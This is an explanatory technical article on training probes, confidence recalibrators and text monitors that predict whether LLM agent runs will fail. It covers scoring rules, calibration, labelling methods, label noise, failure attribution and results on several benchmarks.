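# Training Probes and Recalibrators on Labelled Agent Trajectories to Predict Failure

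## What a failure predictor is and how it is scored

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works through a task in steps. The model writes reasoning, takes an action such as running a command or searching the web, and receives the result, repeating this until it finishes or runs out of budget. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory, or run. A failure predictor is a separate and usually much smaller model that takes all or part of a run and estimates the probability that it will fail. Developers train it on runs whose outcomes they know.

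Failure predictors are meant to reduce the cost of failed runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements that put failure rates between 41% and 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for software agents, failed runs also tend to be longer than successful ones. Failed runs are therefore often the most expensive.

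One such run comes from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an AI assistant to plan, browse and use tools. The task asked for the maximum length in metres of item 9 in the first short that National Geographic released on YouTube, according to the Monterey Bay Aquarium's website. The agent answered 1.3, but the correct answer was 1.8. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) reports that the acting model (the language model that drives the agent) had an average token confidence of 0.927 in its last step. Anyone who took that as the chance of success would have accepted a wrong answer. A small model that Zhang and colleagues had trained on labelled runs gave this run a confidence of 0.276.

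### The quantity to predict

Let Y be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Hₜ be the prefix at step t: the task description and everything that has happened so far. The target is

qₜ = P(Y = 1 | Hₜ),

the probability of eventual success given the prefix. The probability of failure is 1 − qₜ, so a predictor of one is a predictor of the other. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, give the target a concrete reading. Restart the same agent from the same prefix many times, let every copy run to its end, and qₜ is the share of copies that succeed.

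qₜ therefore depends on both the prefix and the agent, and it changes if a stronger model continues from the same half-finished state. A single outcome also cannot show that a prediction was wrong, since runs with qₜ = 0.7 fail three times in ten.

The value falls when the agent deletes the wrong file, for example, and rises when it finds the right one. It cannot drift predictably, because the next value, averaged over all the ways the next step might go, equals the current one. If a predictor's estimates over the same set of runs average 0.9 at the first step and 0.5 at the last, those estimates were wrong at the first step, the last step, or both.

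How much a prefix contains depends on where the run is cut. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cut coding runs at fixed lengths between 5,000 and 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. By 20,000 tokens, 87.51% of the active runs in its main corpus had run a test command, but only 32.80% had edited any code.

### Three kinds of predictor

Logistic regression appears in all three kinds. It multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a sum z, and converts z to a probability p between 0 and 1 with the function p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training chooses the weights that make the recorded outcomes most likely. The sum z is called the logit of p and equals ln(p / (1 − p)).

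A *probe* takes its features from hidden states, the vectors that a language model computes for every token at every layer. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits a logistic regression to the hidden state at the last token of the agent's action, at one chosen layer, without changing the acting model. Probing requires the model's weights, or at least a server that returns its hidden states, and closed commercial models normally provide neither.

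A *recalibrator* uses existing confidence signals, mainly the probability that the acting model assigned to each token it wrote. Zhang and colleagues reduce these signals to 48 summary numbers per run and fit a logistic regression to them. The developer doesn't need access to the model's weights, but does need an interface that returns token probabilities. Wang and colleagues note that most proprietary interfaces do not return these probabilities, especially for models that reason before they answer.

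A *monitor* needs only the text. Wang and colleagues built one by fine-tuning a language model with 0.6 billion parameters using LoRA, which trains small added matrices. Its input is the task description and roughly the last eight steps of the run. They could therefore apply it to Gemini 3 Flash, a closed model, but they could not apply their comparison method, which uses token probabilities.

### Ten runs, three scores

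Suppose a predictor assigns success probabilities to ten runs, four of which succeeded. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Predicted probability of success |
|---|---|
| Succeeded (4 runs) | 0.99, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 |
| Failed (6 runs) | 0.93, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.82 |

The usual measure of ranking, or discrimination, is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run has the higher predicted risk, with ties counted as half. Here all 6 × 4 = 24 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1.0, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

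The predictions are very poorly calibrated, though. A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the runs given 0.8 succeed. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups runs into bins by predicted probability and averages the gap between each bin's mean prediction and its success rate, weighting each bin by its number of runs. The five runs above 0.9 have a mean prediction of 0.96 and a success rate of 0.80, a gap of 0.16. The five between 0.8 and 0.9 have a mean prediction of 0.85 and no successes, a gap of 0.85. The ECE is therefore 0.505.

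The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

For the ten runs it comes to 0.448. A predictor that answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25, and lower is better.

A predictor that instead outputs 0.4 for every run has an ECE of exactly 0, because 40% of the runs succeeded, and an AUROC of 0.5, because it does not distinguish between runs. Raghu and colleagues describe this weakness of ECE as blindness to resolution, which is how well forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. AUROC has the opposite weakness, because any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves it unchanged, however inaccurate the resulting probabilities are.

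The Brier score responds to both faults. If the true probability of success is q, a forecast p has an expected squared error of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probability is the unique best strategy. The second term makes Brier scores hard to compare across benchmarks. For example, where only 5% of runs succeed, a constant forecast of 0.05 scores 0.0475 even though it does not distinguish between runs.

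In practice, a predictor can rank well and still give poor probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained a predictor on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic. Its AUROC was an excellent 0.928, but its Brier score was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 0.5 would get. When they added arithmetic and other tasks to the training data, the Brier score fell to 0.042 while the AUROC rose only to 0.987.

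Whether poor ranking or poor calibration matters more depends on the use. Someone who wants to inspect the riskiest tenth of all runs needs only their order, while someone weighing the chance of success against the resources needed to continue needs an accurate probability. A predictor may also get a high AUROC over many tasks merely by telling hard tasks from easy ones, so some authors also report within-task AUROC, which compares only runs of the same task.

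### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

If the order is good and the probabilities are bad, a small correction on top of the predictor may be enough. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the logit z as its only feature:

p′ = σ(a·z + b).

Temperature scaling has one parameter, a positive number T:

p′ = σ(z / T).

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. In both methods, the original predictor stays fixed, and the developer chooses the parameters that minimise the log loss (the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome) on held-out data. For example, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) set aside 2,000 of about 20,000 graded answers for this purpose in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*.

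A temperature of 2.27 lowers a confidence of 0.95 to about 0.785. The logit of 0.95 is ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.944, dividing by 2.27 gives 1.297, and σ(1.297) is about 0.785. Temperatures above 1 move predictions towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them towards 0 or 1.

Scaling by a single positive temperature T does not change how a predictor ranks runs. If zᵢ > zⱼ, then zᵢ/T > zⱼ/T, and because σ is increasing, σ(zᵢ/T) > σ(zⱼ/T). The AUROC therefore does not change. Platt scaling also preserves the ranking when a is positive, so neither method can fix a poor ranking.

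There is a further limit that is easy to miss. A positive logit stays positive after division by T, so temperature scaling never carries a prediction across 0.5. All ten invented runs start above 0.8, and the six failures would stay above 0.5 at any temperature. Platt scaling can shift them. With a = 5 and b = −13.8, the four successes land at 0.72 or higher, the highest failure drops to 0.30, and the Brier score falls from 0.448 to about 0.018. I chose

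 both values by hand. A fit to these ten runs would never settle, because with perfectly separated outcomes a steeper slope always improves the likelihood. A larger held-out set, in which successes and failures overlap, avoids the problem.

Temperature scaling nonetheless has a good record. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.53% to 1.26% with that one parameter. Kadavath and colleagues found that a language model looked badly miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and that a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three evaluations.

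Results with agents are more mixed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Zhang and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of last-step confidence from 0.424 to 0.139, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610. A single temperature could not have changed the AUROC, but they used cross-validation, and a slightly different temperature in each fold would explain the difference. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell only from 0.686 to 0.436, which is roughly the result to expect when agents mostly fail and their confidences start above one half.

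### Origins in question answering

The idea of training a predictor of a language model's success predates agents. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and marked them right or wrong. They added an output to the model, called a "value head", and fine-tuned the whole model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, they put the question in the training set 20 times labelled as known and 10 times as unknown. The largest model's predictions on held-out trivia questions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. Calibration was often poor on other kinds of task.

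In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes the classifier as a small neural network with three hidden layers, which they tried on five layers of two language models, training on five topics and testing on a held-out one. Kapoor and colleagues later applied the same kind of classifier to a model's proposed answers, with the model's weights frozen. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) probed the hidden states before the model had written anything, and found that under standard decoding a nonlinear probe predicted success little or no better than a linear one.

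### What a multi-step run adds

A trivia answer takes only a few tokens, but an agent's run may take a hundred steps, and an early mistake can spoil all the later ones. Zhang and colleagues use a simple model to show why confidence at the last step tends to be too high. If a task succeeds only when every subgoal succeeds, and the subgoals are independent, the probability of success is the product of the separate probabilities. Twenty subgoals at 0.95 each give 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, so a confidence of 0.95 based on the last step alone would be too high. The product can underestimate the chance of success in real runs, because an agent that sees a failing test can go back and repair its error.

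Tools bring in noise from outside the model. A call to an outside service may fail, or a search may return the wrong page. Token probabilities measure how predictable the model's next words were given that page, so they can be high even when the page is wrong.

Labels are also scarce, because a run usually has only one outcome label, which arrives at the end. The simplest approach gives that label to every prefix of the run, so ten flawless opening steps count as a failure if the agent goes wrong at step 60. This does not bias the target, since the label is a random draw that equals 1 with probability qₜ, and expected log loss is lowest when the prediction equals qₜ. But a single label is a very noisy estimate of qₜ. Kadavath and colleagues could reduce the noise by drawing 30 samples per question, whereas each extra sample for an agent is another whole run, with its own model calls and tool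 use. Zhang and colleagues had at most 500 runs per benchmark, and so at most 500 outcomes, however many thousands of steps those runs contained.

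## Labelling agent trajectories

The easiest way to label a run is to have a program check the result. Wang and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real code repositories, where a run succeeds if the agent's patch passes the project's tests. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) generated runs in AppWorld, which tests tool use, and ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, and labelled each run using the environment's completion signal.

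Such a check takes almost no work per run, but it covers only the end state. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an earlier project, AgentLens, which found that many passing runs of coding agents succeeded through brittle trial and error. AgentLens calls these "lucky passes". Their labels are correct, but a predictor trained on them learns that aimless work often succeeds.

Some checks return a grade rather than a pass or fail. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for tool-using agents, grades each claim in an answer separately. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted a run as successful only if it had no claim-level errors. A more lenient rule would have labelled fewer runs as failures and so produced a different predictor.

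When the reference answer is a letter or a number, a program can check the agent's answer by comparing the two strings. This comparison fails on free text, where a correct answer can take many forms. Zhang and colleagues removed the answer options from GPQA to make it harder, which left them with free-text answers to grade. They gave the question, the reference answer and the agent's answer to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which labelled the agent's answer right or wrong. Its labels agreed with those of human experts 90–95% of the time on a stratified subset.

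Human labels are the most expensive kind and the usual standard for checking other labels. Users of a deployed system provide weak labels for free. *DAAF* (2026) treats outcome reports, corrections, negative reactions and abandonment as evidence of failure, and gives each its own failure score and reliability. Abandonment is hard to interpret because a user may also leave after getting what they needed.

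### What wrong labels do to AUROC

A judge that is right 90–95% of the time can still distort an evaluation badly. Let α be the share of runs labelled "failed" that in fact succeeded, and β the share of runs labelled "successful" that in fact failed. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved that

measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β) / 2,

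provided that the mislabelled runs are a random sample of their true class.

To see why, take one run labelled "failed" and one labelled "successful". If both labels are right, the probability that the predictor ranks the pair as the labels do is its true AUROC, A. If both are wrong, the probability is 1 − A. If only one is wrong, both runs belong to the same class, so the probability is 0.5. Weighting these cases by how often they occur gives the formula, and more errors pull the result towards 0.5.

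The damage depends heavily on how often the agent fails. For a predictor with a true AUROC of 0.80, the formula gives:

| Judge's error rate on each class | Half of the runs fail | 90% of the runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.65 |

In the worst case, 900 of 1,000 runs failed and 100 succeeded. The judge wrongly accepts 90 of the failures and correctly accepts 90 of the successes, so half of its "successful" labels are wrong and β is 0.5. It rejects 810 failures and 10 successes, so α is about 0.012. Benchmarks where agents mostly fail, such as Humanity's Last Exam, are close to this case.

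An overall agreement rate is therefore not enough to correct the result. A better check is to have people grade a sample of the runs the judge accepted and a sample of the runs it rejected. The error shares in the two samples estimate β and α directly, and the developer can then solve the formula for the true AUROC.

Random label errors do less harm to the ranking a predictor learns. Menon and colleagues showed that the scorer with the highest AUROC on the noisy labels also has the highest AUROC on the true ones. Noisy labels do require more data, because their bound on the lost AUROC grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α − β), or about 2 in the worst case above.

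Judge errors do more damage to predicted probabilities. If the judge mislabels 10% of successful runs and 10% of failed runs, runs that truly succeed 2% of the time are labelled "successful" 11.6% of the time (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1). A predictor that fits these labels perfectly will predict 0.116 instead of 0.02, and Platt scaling on more labels from the same judge will not correct the error.

Judges also err more on some runs than on others. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) derives a bound for such uneven errors. Apart from a term for class balance, the bound grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ), where ρ is the highest error probability on any example. This factor is 1.25 at ρ = 0.1 and 5 at ρ = 0.4.

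Label errors that correlate with the predictor's inputs can even raise the measured AUROC. Suppose the judge tends to accept wrong answers that sound confident. A predictor that relies on the agent's confidence will agree with the judge's mistakes, and the evaluation will count each agreement as a correct prediction.

### One label for many steps

Labelling every prefix of a run with the run's outcome gives a valid but noisy target. It also gives long runs more weight, because each step adds an example. If half of the runs fail, and failed runs last 80 steps while successful ones last 20, then 80% of the examples come from failed runs. A predictor that isn't given the step number will then overestimate the chance of failure early in a run. Weighting each example by one over the length of its run removes this imbalance.

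A second problem is that most steps carry little information about the outcome. Baidya and colleagues had three language models read complete failed runs and rate each turn's relevance to the failure from 1 to 5. Only 4.7–11.3% of turns had a mean rating of at least 4, and the first of these came, on average, 59–84% of the way through the run. Human ratings of 50 runs showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.74.

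One alternative to copying the outcome uses the time of the failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tried it on robots, whose control models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. They defined the failure time as the moment when the responsible mistake becomes apparent or, if there is none, when a human operator would take over. They then compared four ways to label a failed run:

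- *Trajectory*: every step counts as failing.
- *Pre-onset*: every step before the failure counts as failing, and training leaves out the later steps.
- *Onset*: only a short window before the failure counts as failing, and training again leaves out the later steps.
- *Post-onset*: the same window and everything after it count as failing.

They expected pre-onset labels to work best because a predictor needs to recognise a run that is about to fail, while steps after the failure show what a failed run looks like. Leaving those steps out also avoids mislabelling them as normal. The two variants with a window instead estimate whether failure is near, so they suit an alarm better than a decision about whether the run is worth continuing.

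The measure was the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. On robot skills absent from the training data, the pre-onset probe scored 39.0%, compared with 30.1% for the strongest learned alternative, which labels every step with the final outcome. On new tasks that used familiar skills, the two scored nearly the same, at 40.2% and 40.4%. These two methods differ in more than their labels, but switching the pre-onset probe to any of the other three labelling schemes also lowered its early detection.

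Gemini found the failure times from video for about one cent per failed run. It is unclear how well this would work for LLM agents, because a wrong assumption in a research task may never become apparent in the transcript, whereas a dropped bowl is visible at once.

### Dense labels from test progress

Coding tasks allow a richer label, because the tests can also grade unfinished work. Wang and colleagues built such labels from recorded runs as follows:

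1. For a prefix ending at step t, start a fresh copy of the task's environment and replay the agent's commands up to that step.
2. Extract the difference between the edited and the original code. This is the intermediate patch.
3. Run the official tests on it. Record the share of "fail-to-pass" tests that now pass (those that fail on the original code and that a correct fix must make pass), and the share of "pass-to-pass" tests that still pass.
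4. If the step edits nothing or leaves a malformed patch, carry the last valid scores forward.
5. If the agent reverts its changes, reset the scores to 0 and 1, the values for the original code.

An invented run with four fail-to-pass tests would get these labels:

| Steps | What happens | Fail-to-pass score |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | The agent reads files | 0 |
| 12 | An edit makes two tests pass | 0.5 |
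| 13–17 | The agent runs commands without editing | 0.5 |
| 18 | An edit leaves a malformed patch | 0.5 |
| 19 | The agent reverts everything | 0 |
| 20 | A new edit makes all four tests pass | 1 |

The scores serve only as extra training targets alongside the final outcome and are not part of the monitor's input. In a test with a 9-billion-parameter acting model and a limit of 5% false aborts, adding the fail-to-pass target raised the share of failed runs caught from 35.5% to 41.7%, or about 16 more of 259. The gain was only 0.4 points at a limit of 10%, and the monitor without the extra target did slightly better at 25%. Also adding the pass-to-pass score gave no further benefit.

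Dense labels thus helped mainly where false aborts had to be rare. They can be used only where a developer can replay the environment and the tests give credit for partial work. Test progress also differs from the chance of success. An agent that has spent 30 steps finding the right line has a score of 0 but may be one edit away from solving the task.

### Learning from outcomes alone

Baidya and colleagues tried to recover step-level information from outcome labels alone, using a technique called multiple-instance learning. One small network gives each turn k a risk score sₖ between 0 and 1, and another gives it a weight πₖ, with weights that sum to 1 over the run. The prediction for the run is

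r = Σ πₖ sₖ,

and training compares only r with the outcome. The networks can therefore learn to put the weight on a few telling turns. If one turn has a risk of 0.95 and 90% of the weight, and the others have a risk of 0.1, then r is 0.865. The ordinary turns don't have to look like failures.

The weights depend on the complete run, so a third network learns to approximate them from the prefix. The final predictor combines the largest weighted risks so far with the output of an ordinary predictor trained on copied labels.

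The combination improved on copied labels in all five datasets. Best accuracy rose from 0.695 to 0.813 on customer-support conversations and from 0.689 to 0.797 on appointment booking. On the two agent benchmarks, it rose only from 0.748 to 0.768 (AppWorld) and from 0.925 to 0.946 (ALFWorld), with overlapping confidence intervals. Copying the outcome to every prefix is therefore a strong baseline for LLM agents, and the combination has not yet shown a clear advantage over it.

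### Locating the faulty step

Other work with few labels addresses a different problem, usually called failure attribution. It starts from a run that has already failed and looks for the step that caused the failure. These labels are harder to get because an expert may need hours to trace a single run, according to Yeh and colleagues, and the answer can be ambiguous. One common definition picks the earliest decisive error, which an annotator could confirm only by correcting that step and running the agent again. Yeh and colleagues instead mark every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure.

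The method trains only on successful runs, 103 in total, so it needs no step labels for training. It compresses the hidden states of a 27-billion-parameter model at each step to 64 numbers, and a small network learns how these numbers normally change over a successful run. In a failed run, each step's anomaly score is the squared distance between its actual state and the one the network reconstructs.

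On 88 failed runs from the same benchmark, the scores ranked faulty steps above others with an AUROC of 0.629, compared with 0.515 for prompting GPT-5. The F1 score, which penalises both missed faulty steps and false alarms, was 0.435, against 0.181 for GPT-5. Isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector that looks at each step separately, reached an F1 of 0.411, so most of the gain over GPT-5 came from using hidden states rather than from modelling how they change across steps.

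The method can't predict failure as it stands, because its threshold flags the top 20% of steps in held-out successful runs. A successful run of 20 steps would contain about four flagged steps on average. Yeh and colleagues evaluated the method only on runs known to have failed.

*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses only failed runs, without step labels. Since most steps in a failed run are ordinary, it extracts the main directions of variation in the hidden states of all steps and selects a band of these directions. Steps that project weakly onto this band get a high error score.

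A wrong click may look harmless while the failed retries that follow look much worse, so a detector tends to pick a step that is too late. One method corrects for this by using the language model's attention to estimate how much each later step draws on each earlier one. It then passes part of the later steps' error scores back to the earlier steps they draw on.

On Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs with human step labels, the method of Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues found the decisive step in 47.6% of the shorter runs and 34.5% of the longer ones. The success-only method of Yeh and colleagues found it in 16.7% and 10.1% with the same language model. The comparison slightly favours the newer method, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used step labels on a fifth of the runs to choose its settings.

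Training on step labels does not seem to improve accuracy much further. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained linear probes on them and reached at most 47.6% and 28.6% on the two parts of Who&When, though with smaller models and different splits. Prompting alone reached up to 52.4% and 39.3% with the best recent models, whereas leading models stayed below 15% when the benchmark appeared in 2025. *AgenTracer* (2025) describes a way to generate failed runs with step labels without hand annotation, but artificial errors may differ from natural ones. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested a classifier trained on deliberately corrupted runs, and it found only 15.9% of the decisive steps in the shorter runs.

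For someone who only wants to predict failure, outcome labels are enough. Step labels become useful when the aim is to debug the agent.

### Splitting by task and recording several attempts

Before training, the developer must split the data by task, so that all runs of a task are in the training set or all are in the test set. Suppose an agent always solves 40 of 100 tasks, always fails 40, and solves the other 20 half the time. If the developer assigns runs at random, nearly every task appears in both sets. A table of each task's success rate in the training data would get a test AUROC of about 0.98 without using any of the steps in the trajectories. The table has no entries for new tasks, so its AUROC on them would be 0.5. A flexible predictor can learn such a table from the task description.

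In the robot experiments, Podolinsky and colleagues' probe scored 67.9% on new runs of tasks from the training set and 40.2% on new tasks.

Wang and colleagues recorded 11 runs of each of their 500 tasks and put all 11 runs of a task in the same split, with 350 tasks for training, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. The same rule applies to anything the developer tunes on data, including the temperature, the layer to probe and the alarm threshold. When each task has only one run, as in Zhang and colleagues' data, splitting by run is the same as splitting by task.

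Splitting by task prevents memorisation, but a predictor can still learn what hard tasks look like in general. It is difficult to separate task difficulty from what happened in a run without several attempts at the same task. For example, failed coding runs tend to be longer, but hard tasks produce both long runs and failures. *Failure as a Process* cites Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs, in which the relationship between length and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty.

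Repeated attempts at a task also provide better training examples. Wang and colleagues paired prefixes of successful and failed runs on the same task, matched by how far each run had progressed. For each pair, they added a penalty of −log σ(s₊ − s₋), where s₊ and s₋ are the monitor's scores for the prefixes from the successful and failed runs. Predicting the task's difficulty does not reduce this penalty, because the difficulty is the same for both prefixes.

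The number of attempts per task affects how many mixed tasks a dataset contains. If the agent solves a task with probability p, then k independent attempts include both outcomes with probability 1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a task the agent solves 70% of the time, this probability is 42% with two attempts and 83% with five. For a task it solves 90% of the time, the probability is 18% with two attempts, 41% with five and 69% with eleven.

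## Recalibrating confidence from token probabilities

Once a developer has labelled runs, the predictor that takes the least compute to train is one that corrects the confidence signals the acting model already produces. One example is Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), by Zhang and colleagues, which uses the token probabilities from every step of a finished run. Fitting it takes less than a second per cross-validation fold, so nearly all the work is in collecting and labelling the runs.

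### From a run to a probability

The developer first records the log-probability of each token the acting model writes and of the most likely alternatives to that token. A log-probability of −0.105 corresponds to a probability of e^(−0.105), or about 0.90. Web pages and command output are excluded because the acting model did not write them.

HTC then summarises each step of the run separately. Let rᵢ be the confidence of token i, μ the mean over the step's tokens and s their standard deviation. The main summaries are

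spread = s / μ,

concentration = max(rᵢ) / μ,

entropy = −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ, where πᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rⱼ.

The 48 features combine such summaries over the whole run:

| Family | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Change across steps | 19 | Largest rise and largest fall in mean confidence between neighbouring steps; difference between the last step and the first |
| First and last steps | 14 | Mean confidence, spread and entropy of each |
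| Stability within steps | 10 | Average spread over all steps |
| Structure | 5 | Number of steps; average tokens per step |

Finally, a logistic regression turns the features f₁ to f₄₈ into a probability of success:

p = σ(w₁f₁ + … + w₄₈f₄₈ + b).

Training minimises the log loss plus a penalty on the weights. An L2 penalty, λΣwⱼ², shrinks all the weights but keeps every feature. An L1 penalty, λΣ|wⱼ|, sets many weights to exactly zero. With L1, the regression kept an average of 23.4 features on GPQA and 4.8 on GAIA.

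Here is an invented run of three steps, in which every token written was also the model's most likely choice:

| Step | Token probabilities | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Mean confidence falls by 0.30 and then rises by 0.35, so the largest fall is −0.30 and the change from first to last step is +0.05. The average spread is 0.18. If the fitted regression has an intercept of 1, a weight of 3 on the largest fall and a weight of −4 on the average spread, the logit is 1 − 0.90 − 0.72 = −0.62. The predicted chance of success is then 0.35, compared with 0.95 from the last step alone.

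Some feature names are misleading. The paper calls one feature "attention entropy", but its formula uses token confidences, not attention weights. This entropy also depends heavily on the length of the step. If all n tokens in a step have the same confidence, the entropy is ln n, whether that confidence is 0.9 or 0.3. Four such tokens give 1.39 and a hundred give 4.61. Four pairs of features also have identical formulas, so HTC has 44 distinct features.

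### Results on three benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues tested HTC on eight benchmarks. SimpleQA, HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain factual questions, while MATH500, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) require harder reasoning. GAIA adds browsing and longer plans. The agents ran in smolagents, an open-source framework in which the model writes its actions as Python code. On SimpleQA, HTC improved on the raw confidence of all six models tested: GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, two GPT-OSS models, DeepSeek-v3.1 and Qwen3-235B. It also helped on GPQA when GPT-4.1 ran in OAgents, a more elaborate framework.

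The main results compare HTC with the confidence the agent states in words and with the average token confidence of its last step. | Benchmark and measure | Stated confidence | Last step | Last step, temperature-scaled | HTC, L2 penalty | HTC, L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, ECE | 0.121 | 0.101 | 0.071 | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| SimpleQA, Brier score | 0.196 | 0.186 | 0.178 | 0.150 | 0.140 |
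| SimpleQA, AUROC | 0.655 | 0.699 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.752 |
| GPQA, ECE | 0.454 | 0.424 | 0.139 | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| GPQA, Brier score | 0.523 | 0.413 | 0.258 | 0.219 | 0.213 |
| GPQA, AUROC | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.610 | 0.704 | 0.706 |
| HLE, ECE | 0.656 | 0.686 | 0.436 | 0.072 | 0.031 |
| HLE, Brier score | 0.531 | 0.561 | 0.278 | 0.098 | 0.090 |
| HLE, AUROC | 0.614 | 0.604 | 0.628 | 0.617 | 0.644 |

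Simply averaging token confidence over the whole run did not achieve this. Its AUROC was 0.692 on SimpleQA, 0.649 on GPQA and 0.551 on HLE, and on two of the three benchmarks this was lower than using the last step alone.

On HLE, ECE falls from 0.686 to 0.031, but AUROC is only 0.644. The agent rarely succeeds on HLE, so uniformly low confidence can be well calibrated without distinguishing successes from failures.

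The scores for last-step confidence on HLE imply a success rate of roughly 10%. A Brier score equals the square of the average gap between confidence and outcome, plus the variance of that gap. Here the average gap is about 0.686 and its square is 0.471, so the variance accounts for the remaining 0.090 of the Brier score of 0.561. If confidence varied little between runs, this is close to the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), which equals 0.09 when the success rate p is 0.10.

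A forecast of 0.10 for every run would therefore have an ECE near 0 and a Brier score of about 0.09, the same as the better version of HTC. HTC ranks the runs somewhat better than chance, but its probabilities are no more accurate overall than this constant. In one of the paper's examples, the agent wrongly answered a question about the tuning of a German folk song with a last-step confidence of 0.973, which HTC lowered to 0.052. This is weak evidence that HTC detected the specific failure, because the constant forecast for HLE would also have given the run only a 10% chance of success.

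Most of the improvement in ECE on HLE probably comes from the intercept b, which lets the regression lower all its predictions to the success rate. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so Platt scaling, which has one, would have been a fairer baseline.

HTC did add information on the other two benchmarks, a little on GPQA and more on SimpleQA. By the same rough calculation, a constant forecast would have a Brier score of about 0.23 on GPQA and 0.18 on SimpleQA. HTC with the L1 penalty scored 0.213 and 0.140.

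### Why more features can hurt

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using the whole run. They compare an ideal predictor that outputs the true success rate for each value of last-step confidence with one that outputs the true success rate for each combination of trajectory features. If those features include last-step confidence, the second predictor's expected Brier score and log loss can never be higher than the first's, because it has all the information the first has.

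That proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to a regression fitted on a few hundred runs, which has to estimate its weights from noisy outcomes. By a standard large-sample approximation, each weight fitted without a penalty adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss on new runs, where n is the number of training runs. With 48 weights and 400 runs, the increase is 0.06. A constant forecast on HLE has a log loss of about 0.325, so the features would have to reduce that loss by nearly a fifth to offset the increase. A penalty makes the increase smaller, and the L1 version, which drops many features, beat the L2 version on every measure in the table above.

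On HLE, the L2 version had an AUROC of 0.617, compared with 0.604 for last-step confidence before temperature scaling and 0.628 after it. The L2 version's AUROC had a standard deviation of about 0.023 across repetitions, so there is no sign that the other 47 features improved the ranking.

The paper also proves a bound on how much worse the L1 version can do on new runs than on its training runs, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. With 400 training runs and 95% confidence, it allows the Brier score to rise by about 0.35, even if the absolute weights sum to 1 and no feature exceeds 1. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of only 0.25.

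*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) later compared HTC with the missing baseline, a logistic regression on a run's mean token probability. The tests covered shell commands, database queries and Python problems, and used three open-weight coding models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. A program graded every run, which ruled out errors by a language-model judge.

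HTC had the higher AUROC in all nine combinations of model and task, with values from 0.575 to 0.800, and the lower Brier score in eight. The exception was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 200 shell tasks, where HTC scored 0.221 and the baseline 0.216. Predicting the agent's 30.3% success rate every time would have scored 0.211, better than both. Each training set for this combination had only about 48 successful runs, or about one for each of HTC's weights.

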